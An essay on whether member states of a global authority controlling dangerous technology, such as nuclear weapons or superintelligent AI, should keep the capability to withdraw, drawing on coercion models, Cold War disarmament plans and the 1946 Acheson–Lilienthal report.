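# Should members of a global authority keep the capability to leave it?

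## What would a member keep, and why would it matter for leaving?

A *global authority* is an international body, existing or proposed, with power to control a dangerous technology or armed force in all its member states. Governments first debated one in 1946, for atomic energy, and researchers have since proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop every state from building AI substantially smarter than humans. Some plans have a *monopoly aim*, meaning that only the authority should possess the dangerous capability. Under the American proposal of 1946, for instance, an international agency would have run the plants that make bomb material, and no government would have had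 its own. A right to leave is hard to reconcile with that aim, because a state that has given up every means of resisting the authority can leave only if the authority lets it.

Suppose two states join the same authority under a clause that lets them withdraw on twelve months' notice. Both give up the forbidden technology. The first also hands over its heavy weapons and buys its electricity and computing from the authority, while the second keeps an army, air defences and its own power stations. Both later give notice, and the authority's council decides to stop them from leaving. It can stop the first state by cutting the power and sending in police, even though that state may have the better legal argument. It would have to fight a war to stop the second. The council may choose to fight, and it may win, but the need for a war gives it a reason to let the second state go that it doesn't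 have with the first.

The Delian League, the alliance of Greek cities that Athens led against Persia in the fifth century BC, included allies with and without their own fleets. When Naxos left, Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation) reports that most of the allies had arranged to pay money instead of supplying ships, so that their citizens could stay at home. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and allies that revolted found themselves "without resources or experience for war". Samos still had a fleet when it revolted, and Thucydides describes forty-four Athenian ships fighting seventy from Samos at the island of Tragia. Athens later sent sixty more ships, and Chios and Lesbos, allies that also still had fleets, added thirty to help keep Samos in the League. Samos's fleet helped it hold out for most of a year,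 but it gave in during the ninth month. According to Thucydides, it pulled down its wall, gave hostages, surrendered its ships and agreed to repay the cost of the war.

### Terms

A *formal exit right* is a legal right to withdraw, written into a treaty or constitution. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave one to every union republic. Stalin (1936) defended the clause against a proposal to delete it, but wanted to limit union status to republics that met certain conditions. A republic had to lie on the Soviet border, because otherwise its right to secede would become "a meaningless scrap of paper". It also needed more than about a million people, because a republic with a very small population and a small army could not expect to survive on its own. Stalin was thinking of foreign enemies and did not mention the Soviet army in the speech, though a seceding republic would have had to face that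 army first. The *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990) added a procedure that required a referendum in the republic. A referendum can show whether the people want to leave, but it does not determine who will enforce the result.

*Effective exit* is the ability to actually withdraw, because the centre (the authority or government a member wants to leave) cannot or will not prevent it. Slovakia had this ability in 1992 without needing an army, because Czech leaders negotiated the separation peacefully, as Butt recounts in *Ins and Outs of Separatist War*.

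*Retained capability* means the forces, materials, equipment, knowledge or computing power that a member keeps under its own control, such as the territorial defence units that Slovenia still had when it left Yugoslavia. It may include *latent capability*, or *latency*, which is the ability to produce a weapon or dangerous system that the member does not yet have. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) defines nuclear latency as having a working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, and counts 32 states that have had one, with Japan arguably the most advanced of those without the bomb. Such plants are *dual-use*, meaning usable for both permitted and forbidden purposes, because they can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. *Hedging* means deliberately keeping latent capability to keep open the option of arming. Ariel Levite, who studied nuclear hedging,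 places it between pursuing the bomb and giving up the pursuit. For example, a government hedges if it runs an enrichment plant that its power stations do not need, in case an ally withdraws its protection.

*Breakout time* is the time from a decision to break or leave an agreement until the forbidden capability is usable. For AI, the time needed to build a data centre gives a rough idea of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve, according to figures Finke (2026) gives in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A state that owned the chips but had nowhere to run them would need roughly that long to build a data centre, plus the time for the forbidden training run itself.

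### When a centre lets a member go

A centre coerces a member that tries to leave when *pV* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the value to the centre of keeping the member, *p* is the chance that coercion works, and *C* is what the centre loses by coercing.

In an invented example, holding a member is worth 10 to the centre. If the member is disarmed, coercion always works and the centre loses 4 by using it, so the centre coerces. If the member has kept an army, coercion works seven times in ten and the centre loses 8 by using it. The expected gain is then 7, which is less than the loss, so the centre lets the member go.

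This simple case for retained capability assumes that *V*, the value to the centre of holding the member, stays fixed. Butt's work on secession gives a reason to doubt this. Statehood gives the departing group more military and economic power to use against the centre, and secession also weakens the centre against its existing rivals. A centre that expects future war with either will prefer to use force now, while it is stronger. In the invented example, suppose the member's army makes the centre fear a hostile neighbour so much that holding the member is worth 14 instead of 10. The expected gain from fighting is then 9.8, more than the 8 the centre would lose by it, so the centre fights. Retained capability helps a member to leave only where it adds more to the centre's losses from coercion than to its fear of what the member will do once outside.

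Other scholars think that central governments fight secessionists mainly to deter others from leaving. Butt accepts the reasoning but finds mixed evidence for it. Of 33 states that faced several secessionist movements, 19 used violence against some but not others, which a fixed wish to deter imitators does not explain. In Butt's data, 75 of the 163 movements led to full-scale war. These movements were groups inside states, many without regular forces. A global authority would deal with governments, so the proportion does not apply to it, though the two motives probably do.

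The centre also has to know what the member has kept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes how Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 with a better army than Russia believed it had. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and proving it would have meant revealing plans that depended on secrecy. A member that keeps forces in case it leaves the authority has the same problem. Forces the centre does not know about cannot deter it, but if the member shows them in detail, the centre can prepare against them.

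### Why a promise not to coerce is weak

The centre could write into its charter that it will never use force against a leaver. But this promise faces a *commitment problem*, in which others do not believe a promise because the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Austria and Germany would not attack. Once its army had grown, however, Russia would have had good reason to push harder, and all three governments could see that.

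Fearon puts the problem in a model of two states that divide something of value in each period. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and with a higher probability *p*₂ from the next period on. War costs the declining state *c*, and both sides discount each later period by a factor *δ* between 0 and 1. Once it is stronger, the rising state demands a share of *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *δ*), which leaves the other just willing to accept. The declining state can foresee this. It does better to fight at once if

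*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Disarmament in favour of a central authority fits the model, with the centre as the rising side. Suppose the centre's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the member hands over its forces, with *δ* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.5. The centre can then permanently demand 95 percent of whatever is in dispute. The left side of the condition is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005, so the member should resist before it disarms or, more realistically, decline to disarm. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The result depends on the size and speed of the shift in power, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) extends this point to several other causes of war.

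The kind of attack the model predicts is called a *preventive attack*, meant to stop another party from becoming stronger. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

Civil wars offer the nearest real test, because peace within one state requires at least one side to give up its army. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiation, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. The parties to civil wars could often agree on terms. Seventeen of the 41 civil wars reached formal negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft cease-fire. Walter argues that the talks broke down over disarmament, because a side that lays down its weapons can no longer enforce the deal or survive an attack, so it does not trust promises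 about what comes afterwards. Even a plan that is 95 percent safe may look too dangerous to the people who must disarm.

Walter's remedy is an outside power that guarantees the settlement and has enough force to punish whichever side breaks it. If an authority held all the force, no such outside power would exist. The authority would have to rely on its own courts, voting rules and divided command, and Walter notes that new institutions staffed by former enemies reassure nobody at first. Governments that join an authority by treaty, however, have not just been killing each other's citizens, so they may trust it sooner than rebels trust a president. In Fearon's model, a rising state can also gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. By the same logic, an authority might want its members to keep some capability, because this would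 make its promise easier to believe.

### What retained capability does

Walter lists the means by which independent states make agreements stick, and they sort into three functions that a member's retained capability could serve.

Some capabilities help a member resist coercion. Ground troops, air defences, fortified borders and allies make it harder for the centre to seize territory or arrest a government. In the terms above, they lower *p* and raise *C*.

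The ability to retaliate does not change *p*. A missile force may be unable to keep an army out, but it can threaten enough damage to outweigh what the attacker would gain by winning. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, and some analysts argue that even the ability to build them has a similar but weaker effect.

The remaining function is to let a state survive without the authority's services. For that it needs supplies of food, electricity, fuel, medicine and, increasingly, computing that the centre cannot cut off. A state without them may have to rejoin within weeks, even if it is impossible to invade. Finke describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding a key. Depending on what else ran on the same chips, the centre might be able to coerce a member under such a scheme with almost no effort. Self-sufficiency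 removes this easy option, so a centre determined to keep the member has to consider force.

A single asset can serve more than one function. A reactor supplies electricity after exit and, with reprocessing, plutonium for a threat.

### The case against keeping anything

The capabilities that let a member leave safely can also make it dangerous while it stays. Retained equipment and trained staff shorten breakout time, and a member can cheat by using them in secret without giving notice. Open withdrawal is hardly better if it starts a race. Scher and colleagues fear that once one country leaves to build superintelligence, others will follow, and their draft would require a departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. Other states could still use force against it afterwards if it tried to build the forbidden system.

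A member could use its capability to blackmail the others without ever breaking out. According to Whitlark and Mehta, West Germany used its latent nuclear capacity to bargain hard with the United States during the Cold War. A member of an authority could likewise threaten to leave whenever a vote went against it, and the members with the most dangerous industries would win the most concessions.

The risk of disaster also grows with the number of members that keep the capability. Suppose twenty states each keep a technology that could kill everyone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that disaster in any year, by accident or design. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one state causes it within fifty years is about 63 percent. For a single holder with the same yearly risk, it is about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between them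 comes from the number of holders and would remain even if every holder had good intentions.

A capability that one member keeps as insurance can also threaten the others. A state that sees its neighbour keep a dual-use plant cannot tell whether the neighbour fears the authority or plans to attack, so it keeps a plant too. Kocher, drawing on work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, adds that secrecy and ambiguity make this worse. If rivals can see a weapons programme clearly, they can threaten to strike before it is finished, so the state has little reason to start one. War comes when rivals have to guess, as they did about Iraq in 2003, when they guessed wrong and invaded. Open declaration and inspection would reduce the guessing, but inspectors can count centrifuges or chips more easily than they can establish what a government intends to do with them. The fear could be stronger with AI.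 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, uses Fearon's argument to predict a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

### Two errors

If members keep too little capability to leave, the authority may become a tyranny they cannot escape, but if they keep too much, it may be impossible to stop a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge that risk smaller than the one on the present course, where states and companies race towards superintelligence.

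Whether that judgement holds for full disarmament depends on how likely an authority with all the force is to abuse it, and on how much each retained capability adds to the chance of disaster. Nobody has measured either. Extinction is permanent, whereas a tyranny might end through revolt or reform from within, although an authority with sole control of the decisive weapons would have removed the usual means of ending its rule. The answer also depends on which capability a member keeps, since an army or a power station does not carry the same risk as a bomb.

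Each error also makes the other more likely. Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He also expects violations to become more likely if the agreement leaves governments too little sovereignty. A state that fears it can never leave may refuse to join. It may also join but hide part of what it was supposed to hand over, leaving the authority with a secret capability when it might have had a declared one to inspect.

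## Must a global authority hold a monopoly of dangerous force?

The main argument for leaving members with no dangerous force is that the authority could not otherwise control the strongest of them. Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that only a world state could reliably end the danger of nuclear war. It would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing governments and keep enough power to stop anyone from building more. Without this monopoly, Craig argues, it could not make a nuclear-armed country obey its laws, and the two would eventually come into conflict, leading to war, the collapse of the authority, or both.

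If a member can destroy the centre's cities, what the centre would lose by coercing it, *C*, is larger than almost any value *V* that the centre could place on keeping it. Suppose an authority forbids undeclared enrichment plants. It can seize a plant built by a small member, but if a member with several hundred missiles builds one, the authority can protest and impose sanctions but cannot safely send troops. It can then enforce its law only against the members that could do the least harm.

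Craig takes the definition of a world state from Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations. Wendt's world state has a monopoly of force that its subjects, the nations of the world, regard as legitimate. It is sovereign, so it can make law and enforce it on all of them. It can also act as a single agent, as a national government does when it signs a treaty. Wendt sees "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" as the key problem for any weaker world government.

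Craig defends only the monopoly and the other states' acceptance of it, and leaves the remaining features of a world state for later discussion. Those features would determine how a world state treated a member that wanted to leave. A sovereign in Wendt's sense makes and enforces the law on leaving, so a formal exit right would last only as long as the sovereign chose to honour it.

The monopoly Craig has in mind also covers the latent capability to make weapons. Craig writes that the nuclear powers would accept a world state only with a guarantee that no member kept nuclear weapons or "had the ability to rebuild them". Yet Craig accepts that nobody can disinvent the bomb, so members would still know how to build one. An authority can close enrichment plants and remove stockpiles, which might lengthen the time a member would need to build a bomb from weeks to years. In practice, its monopoly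 would be a long head start over any member that tried to rearm, and it would need permanent inspection to keep that lead.

Craig's conclusion that "an incomplete nuclear order is no order at all" is too strong if the aim is to make nuclear war less likely. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war. If six of them handed their weapons to an authority and three refused, the authority and those three would make only six pairs. Many of the 36 pairs are friendly, so the risk would not fall in proportion, and the three that refused might be the most dangerous of the nine. Still, the transfer would rule out some possible wars. Craig's argument does hold for enforcement, because the authority could not enforce its law on the three that refused.

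### The American programme of 1961

The United States proposed something close to a full monopoly during the Cold War. The State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) sets out a programme of "general and complete disarmament" that the government had put before the UN General Assembly. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would limit their armed forces to 2.1 million each, and all states would stop making nuclear material for weapons. A new International Disarmament Organization would verify each stage before the next began. In the second stage, states would make deeper cuts and set up a permanent UN Peace Force. By the end of the third, each state would have only the non-nuclear forces it needed to keep internal order, and "no state would have the military power to challenge" the Peace Force.

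The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on such forces. In his *Foreword* (1963), he described the policy as a call for limited world government "without labeling it that" and suspected that its sponsors had not fully understood what it implied.

The programme has no withdrawal clause. A member that tried to leave after the third stage would have had little more than police and light troops to defend itself, and observers might have been watching even those. The fuller American treaty outline that followed in 1962 would have placed observers at ports, railway centres and air bases and required notice of large troop movements. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study for the US disarmament agency, concludes that these rules would also have covered the forces for internal order.

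The allowance for internal order would also have favoured large members. A country of several hundred million people needs far more police and troops to keep order than an island state, so it could have kept a force big enough to make an occupation slow and costly, while the island could not.

Some readers of the 1965 study in draft suggested letting states keep control of their arms factories, patents and contracts, but only as agents of the world force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* rejects this because a state that controlled the factories could cripple the force by withholding supplies. By this reasoning, the authority needs to control the arms industries as well as the weapons. A member that gave up its arms industries would also be less self-sufficient after leaving.

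### Deudney's alternative

Daniel Deudney, a political theorist, agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons are too dangerous for a world of fully independent states, but rejects a world state as the remedy. Craig reports two objections. The first is that governments also kill people on a vast scale, which Deudney calls "death by state". A tyrannical world state could do this with no outside power to stop it, and its victims would have nowhere to go.

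Deudney also argues that a world government would not need so much force. National governments keep armies largely because other states threaten them. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military forces that states normally keep against foreign threats, and with them the means of oppression.

Deudney instead proposes a *negarchy*, in which members restrain one another through divided powers, binding law and strong arms-control institutions. This differs from an anarchy, where nobody stands above the states, and from a hierarchy, where one body does. Deudney takes the early United States as a model. In a hypothetical negarchy, one body might run the inspections, another the courts and a third the armed force, each with staff from rival states. An order to attack a member would take effect only if all three agreed.

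Even with no foreign enemies, a global authority would want a force for use against its members, and that is the force that threatens a member trying to leave. The argument about foreign enemies therefore does not settle the question of exit. Craig points out that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and asks how a regime responsible for finding them could avoid building up the powers of a state. Deudney's point does help in one respect, because an army that never has to meet a foreign surprise attack can have slower procedures and a divided command, both of which would make it harder to use against a member.

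It is less clear whether the members of a negarchy would keep arms of their own. Deudney wants an arms-control regime so important that even the strongest states depend on it for their security, and Craig takes this to mean that they would give up their nuclear weapons. If so, they would rely on the divisions inside the authority to restrain it, and if those failed, they would be no better able to leave than the members of a world state. If they kept nuclear weapons as one of the restraints, the authority would again have members it could not coerce.

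### Could one member dominate the authority?

Craig mainly objects to Deudney that such an order would in practice be American. Deudney and John Ikenberry had called in 2012 for the United States to use its power to spread liberal institutions, and Craig argues that no other state could set up Deudney's regime. Russia and China would refuse to submit to it, as Stalin refused the American plan for atomic control in 1946. The liberal members would then need to keep their own weapons and a strong central command to face the states outside, which is roughly the present situation.

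Craig considers two ways around this. The liberal states could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but that may never happen, and waiting makes little sense if the danger is urgent. The United States could instead try to gain enough nuclear superiority to force them to join. That would risk the very war Deudney wants to prevent, and success would produce a hierarchy under Washington.

The prediction that Russia and China would refuse is easy to believe. Craig asks whether the United States would disarm under a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials, and it plainly would not. The argument that Deudney's scheme would lead to American rule is weaker. It rests partly on the 2012 article, which was about American strategy, whereas Deudney's later proposal describes a general arms-control regime. It also rests on an American lead in power that Craig calls the "unipolar moment".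 If China can now help to found such a regime or block it, the regime need not be American. For instance, the United States and China would both lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose for AI. The two countries might then fight over who controlled the regime, which could be just as hard to settle.

The same objection applies to Craig's own world state. Somebody has to staff its inspectorate, pay for its army and choose its commanders, and Craig accepts that the great powers will refuse a world government that one of them dominates. Craig proposes that they compromise out of shared fear of nuclear war, but offers no rule that would stop one of them from gaining control later. That country would then have the only nuclear weapons on earth, whereas capturing part of a negarchy would give it control of only one institution among several.

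Hans Morgenthau, a leading American scholar of power politics, had concluded by about 1960 that safety required a world state with "a monopoly of the most destructive instruments of violence". But as Craig recounts, he also thought that rivals would not disarm until they had settled the political contest behind their arms race. The two superpowers would have had to create a body stronger than either of them, which neither would do. They faced the same problem as the rebels in Walter's civil wars.

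### What would the force do against a state that rearmed?

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, warned against expecting an ideal strategy for a world force facing industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He thought it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He had already raised three doubts in his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005). A world authority's threat of massive retaliation might not be credible, its forces might be open to surprise attack, and its members might lack the resolve for "an awful collective decision" when a violation was small or gradual.

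Suppose a large industrial member expels the inspectors and starts enriching uranium, but attacks nobody. The authority could threaten to destroy its cities, but few would believe it would kill millions of its own subjects over an enrichment plant. It could impose a blockade, which might take years to work against a country that produced its own food and fuel. It could send troops to seize the plants, but they would have to arrive before the first bomb was ready.

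In a hypothetical case, a member needs six months to build a bomb. The authority takes one month to establish the facts, two to agree on action and four to assemble an army, so it arrives a month late. It could save time by letting a commander act without a vote, but the commander could then also attack a member that had broken no rule. Or it could remove more equipment from all members in advance, so that building a bomb took a year, but members would then have less to rely on if they left lawfully. Either change would help the authority stop a bomb, but would also make a lawful exit easier to stop.

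Troops could also be in place beforehand. In a chapter of Bloomfield's *International Military Forces* (1964), Schelling suggested stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had proposed having no bases in the twelve most populous states, and Sohn later listed islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon as possible sites. Troops inside an industrial country could reach its factories within hours, but its government could surround them just as quickly. Bloomfield also worried about this, and thought the force's location and command might decide whether individual nations could seize it.

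Schelling's 1963 article leaves open who would command a global authority's force. He remarked that a distrustful political authority might even appoint generals who ruled on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Clark and Sohn would have barred nationals of the twelve most populous states from the top command, and Sohn suggested giving command to a committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small nations. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objects that Sohn gave no evidence that a committee could command such a force. The State Department's programme gave the major powers permanent seats on the commission that would direct the disarmament organisation, but did not settle who would command the Peace Force.

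A veto could protect a member as well as an army could. If each major power could veto any use of the authority's force, it could block an attack on itself and leave even if it had kept no army. This protection would last only while the force's commanders obeyed the vote, and it would also shield a power that was secretly rearming. The American plan of 1946 would have removed the veto over punishing violators.

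Planning would also be awkward for a world force, because its staff would have to plan invasions of its own members, probably with officers from those countries in the room. Schelling noted that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. He also expected the choice of the world force's strategy to become a central concern of world politics, because the strategy would shape world politics.

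Whether members would want a force that could defeat them depends partly on how safe they are without it. A small state next to a large one often cannot defend itself anyway, so it gives up little by disarming and gains protection if its neighbour disarms too. A great power that disarmed would give up its ability to refuse the authority's orders.

A compromise might be a force that can defeat any single member but not several together. Suppose ten large members keep 100,000 troops each and the authority has 250,000. The authority could stop a lone violator, but if it attacked an innocent member, it might face a coalition of three or more, which would outnumber it. This works only if the other members can tell whether the target is innocent and are willing to fight for it. A coalition of violators could resist the authority in the same way.

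The UN operation in the Congo, which began in 1960, offers some evidence of how members control an international force. Member states supplied the troops, and some withdrew them or threatened to when they disliked UN policy. Ghana and Guinea threatened to put their troops at the disposal of the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. National contingents gave members a check on the force but also made it unreliable.

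The operation's mandate changed too, and troops who were first ordered to stay out of the Congo's internal conflicts ended up helping to defeat a secession. At first they could fire only in self-defence. Within a year the Security Council had allowed them to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war. In the winter of 1962–63 they moved against the breakaway province of Katanga, and its secession collapsed. The comparison with a member leaving a global authority is loose, because Katanga was trying to leave the Congo, not the UN, and had foreign mercenaries on its side.

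### Who would keep capability under a partial monopoly?

Schelling (2009) recalls in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that the plans for general and complete disarmament died in the 1960s. If governments ever create a global authority, it seems more likely to hold a partial monopoly of dangerous force than a full one, and the members that kept dangerous capability would probably be those that have it now. They can refuse to join until the terms suit them, and by Craig's own argument nobody can safely force them in.

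Even a complete ban on nuclear weapons might leave some states much closer to having a bomb than others. Schelling, quoted in First Things (2009), expected the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen more countries to keep plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide the materials needed to stay close to having a weapon. On either estimate, most states would have no such capability.

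Some small states could leave, as well as great powers. An authority may gain so little from holding a small state with no reactors, chip factories or ambitions that even easy coercion is not worth the trouble. In that case *V*, the value of holding the member, is low. But *V* depends more on what a member could build outside the authority than on its size. A small, rich country with good physicists and no army would be in the worst position, because the authority would have a strong reason to hold it and little difficulty doing so.

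Such a country could look for a protector. A great power that had kept its arsenal might promise to defend any member that left lawfully, acting as the outside guarantor that Walter recommends for civil wars. The small country would then depend on the great power's goodwill instead of the authority's, and could probably leave only when that suited its protector.

Unequal exit would also affect members that stayed, because the great powers could shape the authority's rules by threatening to leave and most small states could not. Under a full monopoly, members would at least start out more equal, since none could leave by force, but a member that came to dominate the authority would not need to leave. Clark and Sohn tried to prevent such dominance by keeping the most populous states out of the top command. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objects that their plan would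 have made the militarily important parts of the world unimportant and vice versa, with no evidence that this was feasible. The plan would also have needed the agreement of the large states, which had little reason to give it.

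## What did the 1946 plans for atomic control leave in national hands?

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee led by Under Secretary Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The board's leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

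The board proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run the activities that could lead to a bomb, while nations kept the rest under licence. No nation would legally own atomic weapons, the material for them or the plants that made it. But the board also planned for the Authority's collapse, and wanted the major powers to be able to rearm at about the same speed if it came.

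### Why inspection was not enough

The board unanimously rejected a simpler plan, under which each nation would have run its own atomic plants, promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors. The Acheson–Lilienthal report explains that much of the work has both peaceful and military uses, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. Each nation would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

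The inspections would also have been intrusive. The board cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check individual workers as well as meters and accounts, and track where scientists worked. The board doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. It also thought inspectors who did no research themselves would fail to recognise new ways of making a bomb.

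The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed forbidding nations certain activities outright, whatever their purpose. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, the opening of a national mine would be a "red light", and other states could act without waiting for proof of misuse. This would make inspection much easier for the forbidden activities, but not for the ones that nations kept.

### What nations would keep

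The Authority alone would mine and refine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that made plutonium and do research on atomic explosives. Nations and private companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and industry, run small research reactors and, later, run power reactors. The board wanted the Authority to lease them the fuel for all these reactors and approve the designs.

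The board had considered giving the Authority control of everything atomic, but thought such a monopoly would be "hard to live under". The Acheson–Lilienthal report says it would have disrupted American industry and encouraged some of the same suspicion and deceit as inspection. Leaving safe work to nations would also keep the Authority's scientists in touch with outside experts.

A country with a licensed power reactor would have depended on the Authority for fuel. The Authority would still own the fuel, and the reactor would use it up without making more. A country that left would keep the reactor and any fuel in it, but the only lawful supplier of more would be the Authority. The board suggested allocating these reactors by competitive bids and expected countries short of coal, oil and water power to bid the most. Those countries would then have been the easiest to coerce by withholding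 fuel.

### The strategic balance

The Acheson–Lilienthal report set several tests for any plan, including early warning of violations and a manageable system of enforcement. Another was that if the plan failed, a nation "such as the United States" should still be relatively secure compared with any other. To meet this test, the report called for the Authority's charter to fix the locations of its plants and stockpiles.

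In 1946 the American bomb programme's main sites were Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, all in the United States. Other nations could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The board proposed that the Authority build similar plants in other countries until there was a "strategic balance" among nations.

The Authority could not have defended these plants. The board thought a UN guard might be desirable, but that against the host country's army it could be "little more than a token". Protection would come from spreading the plants among nations. If one nation seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. It would also be an unmistakable warning. The board expected "a year or more" to pass before the seized plants could produce enough weapons to influence a war significantly.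 To keep that interval long, the Authority would design its plants to minimize the danger, hold small stockpiles and store material in forms unsuitable for bombs.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, interprets this to mean that threatened states could use the Authority's plants in their region to arm themselves, and that others would be expected to declare war on the violator. The Acheson–Lilienthal report supports the first part of this reading in its account of the transition, which says that clear danger signals would give Americans time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

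The plan therefore created a legal monopoly but left countries able to make bombs. A host country would own no bomb plant, but it would have one within its borders and an army strong enough to seize it. It would need about a year to make a bomb. This would be unacceptable in Craig's world state, whose members must be unable to rebuild their weapons.

### Would the balance have helped a member to leave?

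The board planned for seizure and collapse, but its arrangement would also have affected lawful withdrawal. A host that wanted to leave could take the plants on its territory and, after a year or so, have bombs to deter anyone from forcing it back. Until then it would have to rely on its ordinary army. The other members' loss from coercing it, *C*, would rise sharply once the first bombs were ready, so they would have the most reason to attack during the year of warning that protected them.

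How many bombs a state needs also depends on what it wants them for. The board estimated how long a state would take to make enough bombs to affect a war. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, estimated in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a nation might make one bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner with secret preparation. He added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb. But a single bomb might give some protection to a state that wanted to deter an invasion, so a host might be able to defend its exit sooner than the board's estimate suggests.

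Secret preparation could also upset the balance between host countries. Suppose three countries have identical plants, and each country could make ten bombs within one year of seizing its plants. If one country seizes its plants in January and the other two do the same in February, the first has a lead of one month. If the first has also secretly built its weapons workshops beforehand and needs only six months to make the bombs, its lead is seven months. Spreading the plants evenly does not remove this advantage, so the Authority would still have to look for hidden workshops.

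False alarms would have been another danger. A government might send troops into one of the Authority's plants to end a strike or stop a theft. A neighbour that waited to find out why could lose weeks in a race to rearm, but if it seized the plant on its own territory at once, a third country would have reason to do the same. The prospect of everyone rearming might deter a deliberate seizure, but it could also make the whole agreement collapse over a local incident.

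### States without plants

The report promised that there would be no need for insecurity among "any of the major powers". It offered less to countries that would host none of the dangerous plants. They could use tracers, run research reactors and bid for a power reactor, and their citizens could join the Authority's staff. The board suggested that if the Authority suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it should have to persuade a body such as the International Court before entering. This requirement would have given small and large states the same legal protection.

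None of this would have helped a small state much if its neighbour seized a bomb plant, because the small state would have had no similar plant to seize. It might have had a licensed power reactor, but the board thought that turning the fuel from one reactor into a small number of weapons would take two or three years. Nuclear Policy 101 estimates that a research reactor would need perhaps ten years or more to make enough plutonium for one bomb. A state without plants would have had to rely on a host country for protection.

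The Authority could have shared the insurance more widely by putting plants in more countries, but each new host would have been another government able to seize a plant and make bombs. The board said that the plants must be located on strategic grounds, but it did not say how many countries should have them.

### Denaturing

The estimate of two or three years for a power reactor depended on *denaturing*, which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element so that the mixture would fuel a reactor but not readily make a bomb. Isotopes of an element differ in atomic weight but have nearly identical chemistry, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. A government that wanted the bomb material back would need large and complicated separation plants. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, because the plan to distribute harmless fuel freely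 depended on it.

The board had itself cautioned that new discoveries might one day make denatured material usable in bombs. On 9 April, less than two weeks after the report was published, a Department of State (1946) press release carried a further warning from twelve scientists of the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They thought a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. In some cases, they said, denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

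Denaturing has worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium, which is mostly uranium-238, still cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, so denaturing is a real barrier for a country with no enrichment plant. For plutonium, the board relied on isotopes that build up when fuel stays in a power reactor for a long time. These emit stray neutrons that can set off a simple bomb too early and weaken the explosion. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that some of the board's scientific advisers already knew that better bomb designs might solve this problem. Tests in the late 1940s proved those designs, and plutonium from power reactors can make bombs with yields of several kilotons or more.

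A country with a plutonium-fuelled power reactor would therefore have been closer to a bomb than the board assumed. It would still have had to remove the radioactive waste from the fuel and build the weapon, but it could have skipped separating isotopes. Many states that seemed to have only safe technology would have had a latent capability to make a bomb.

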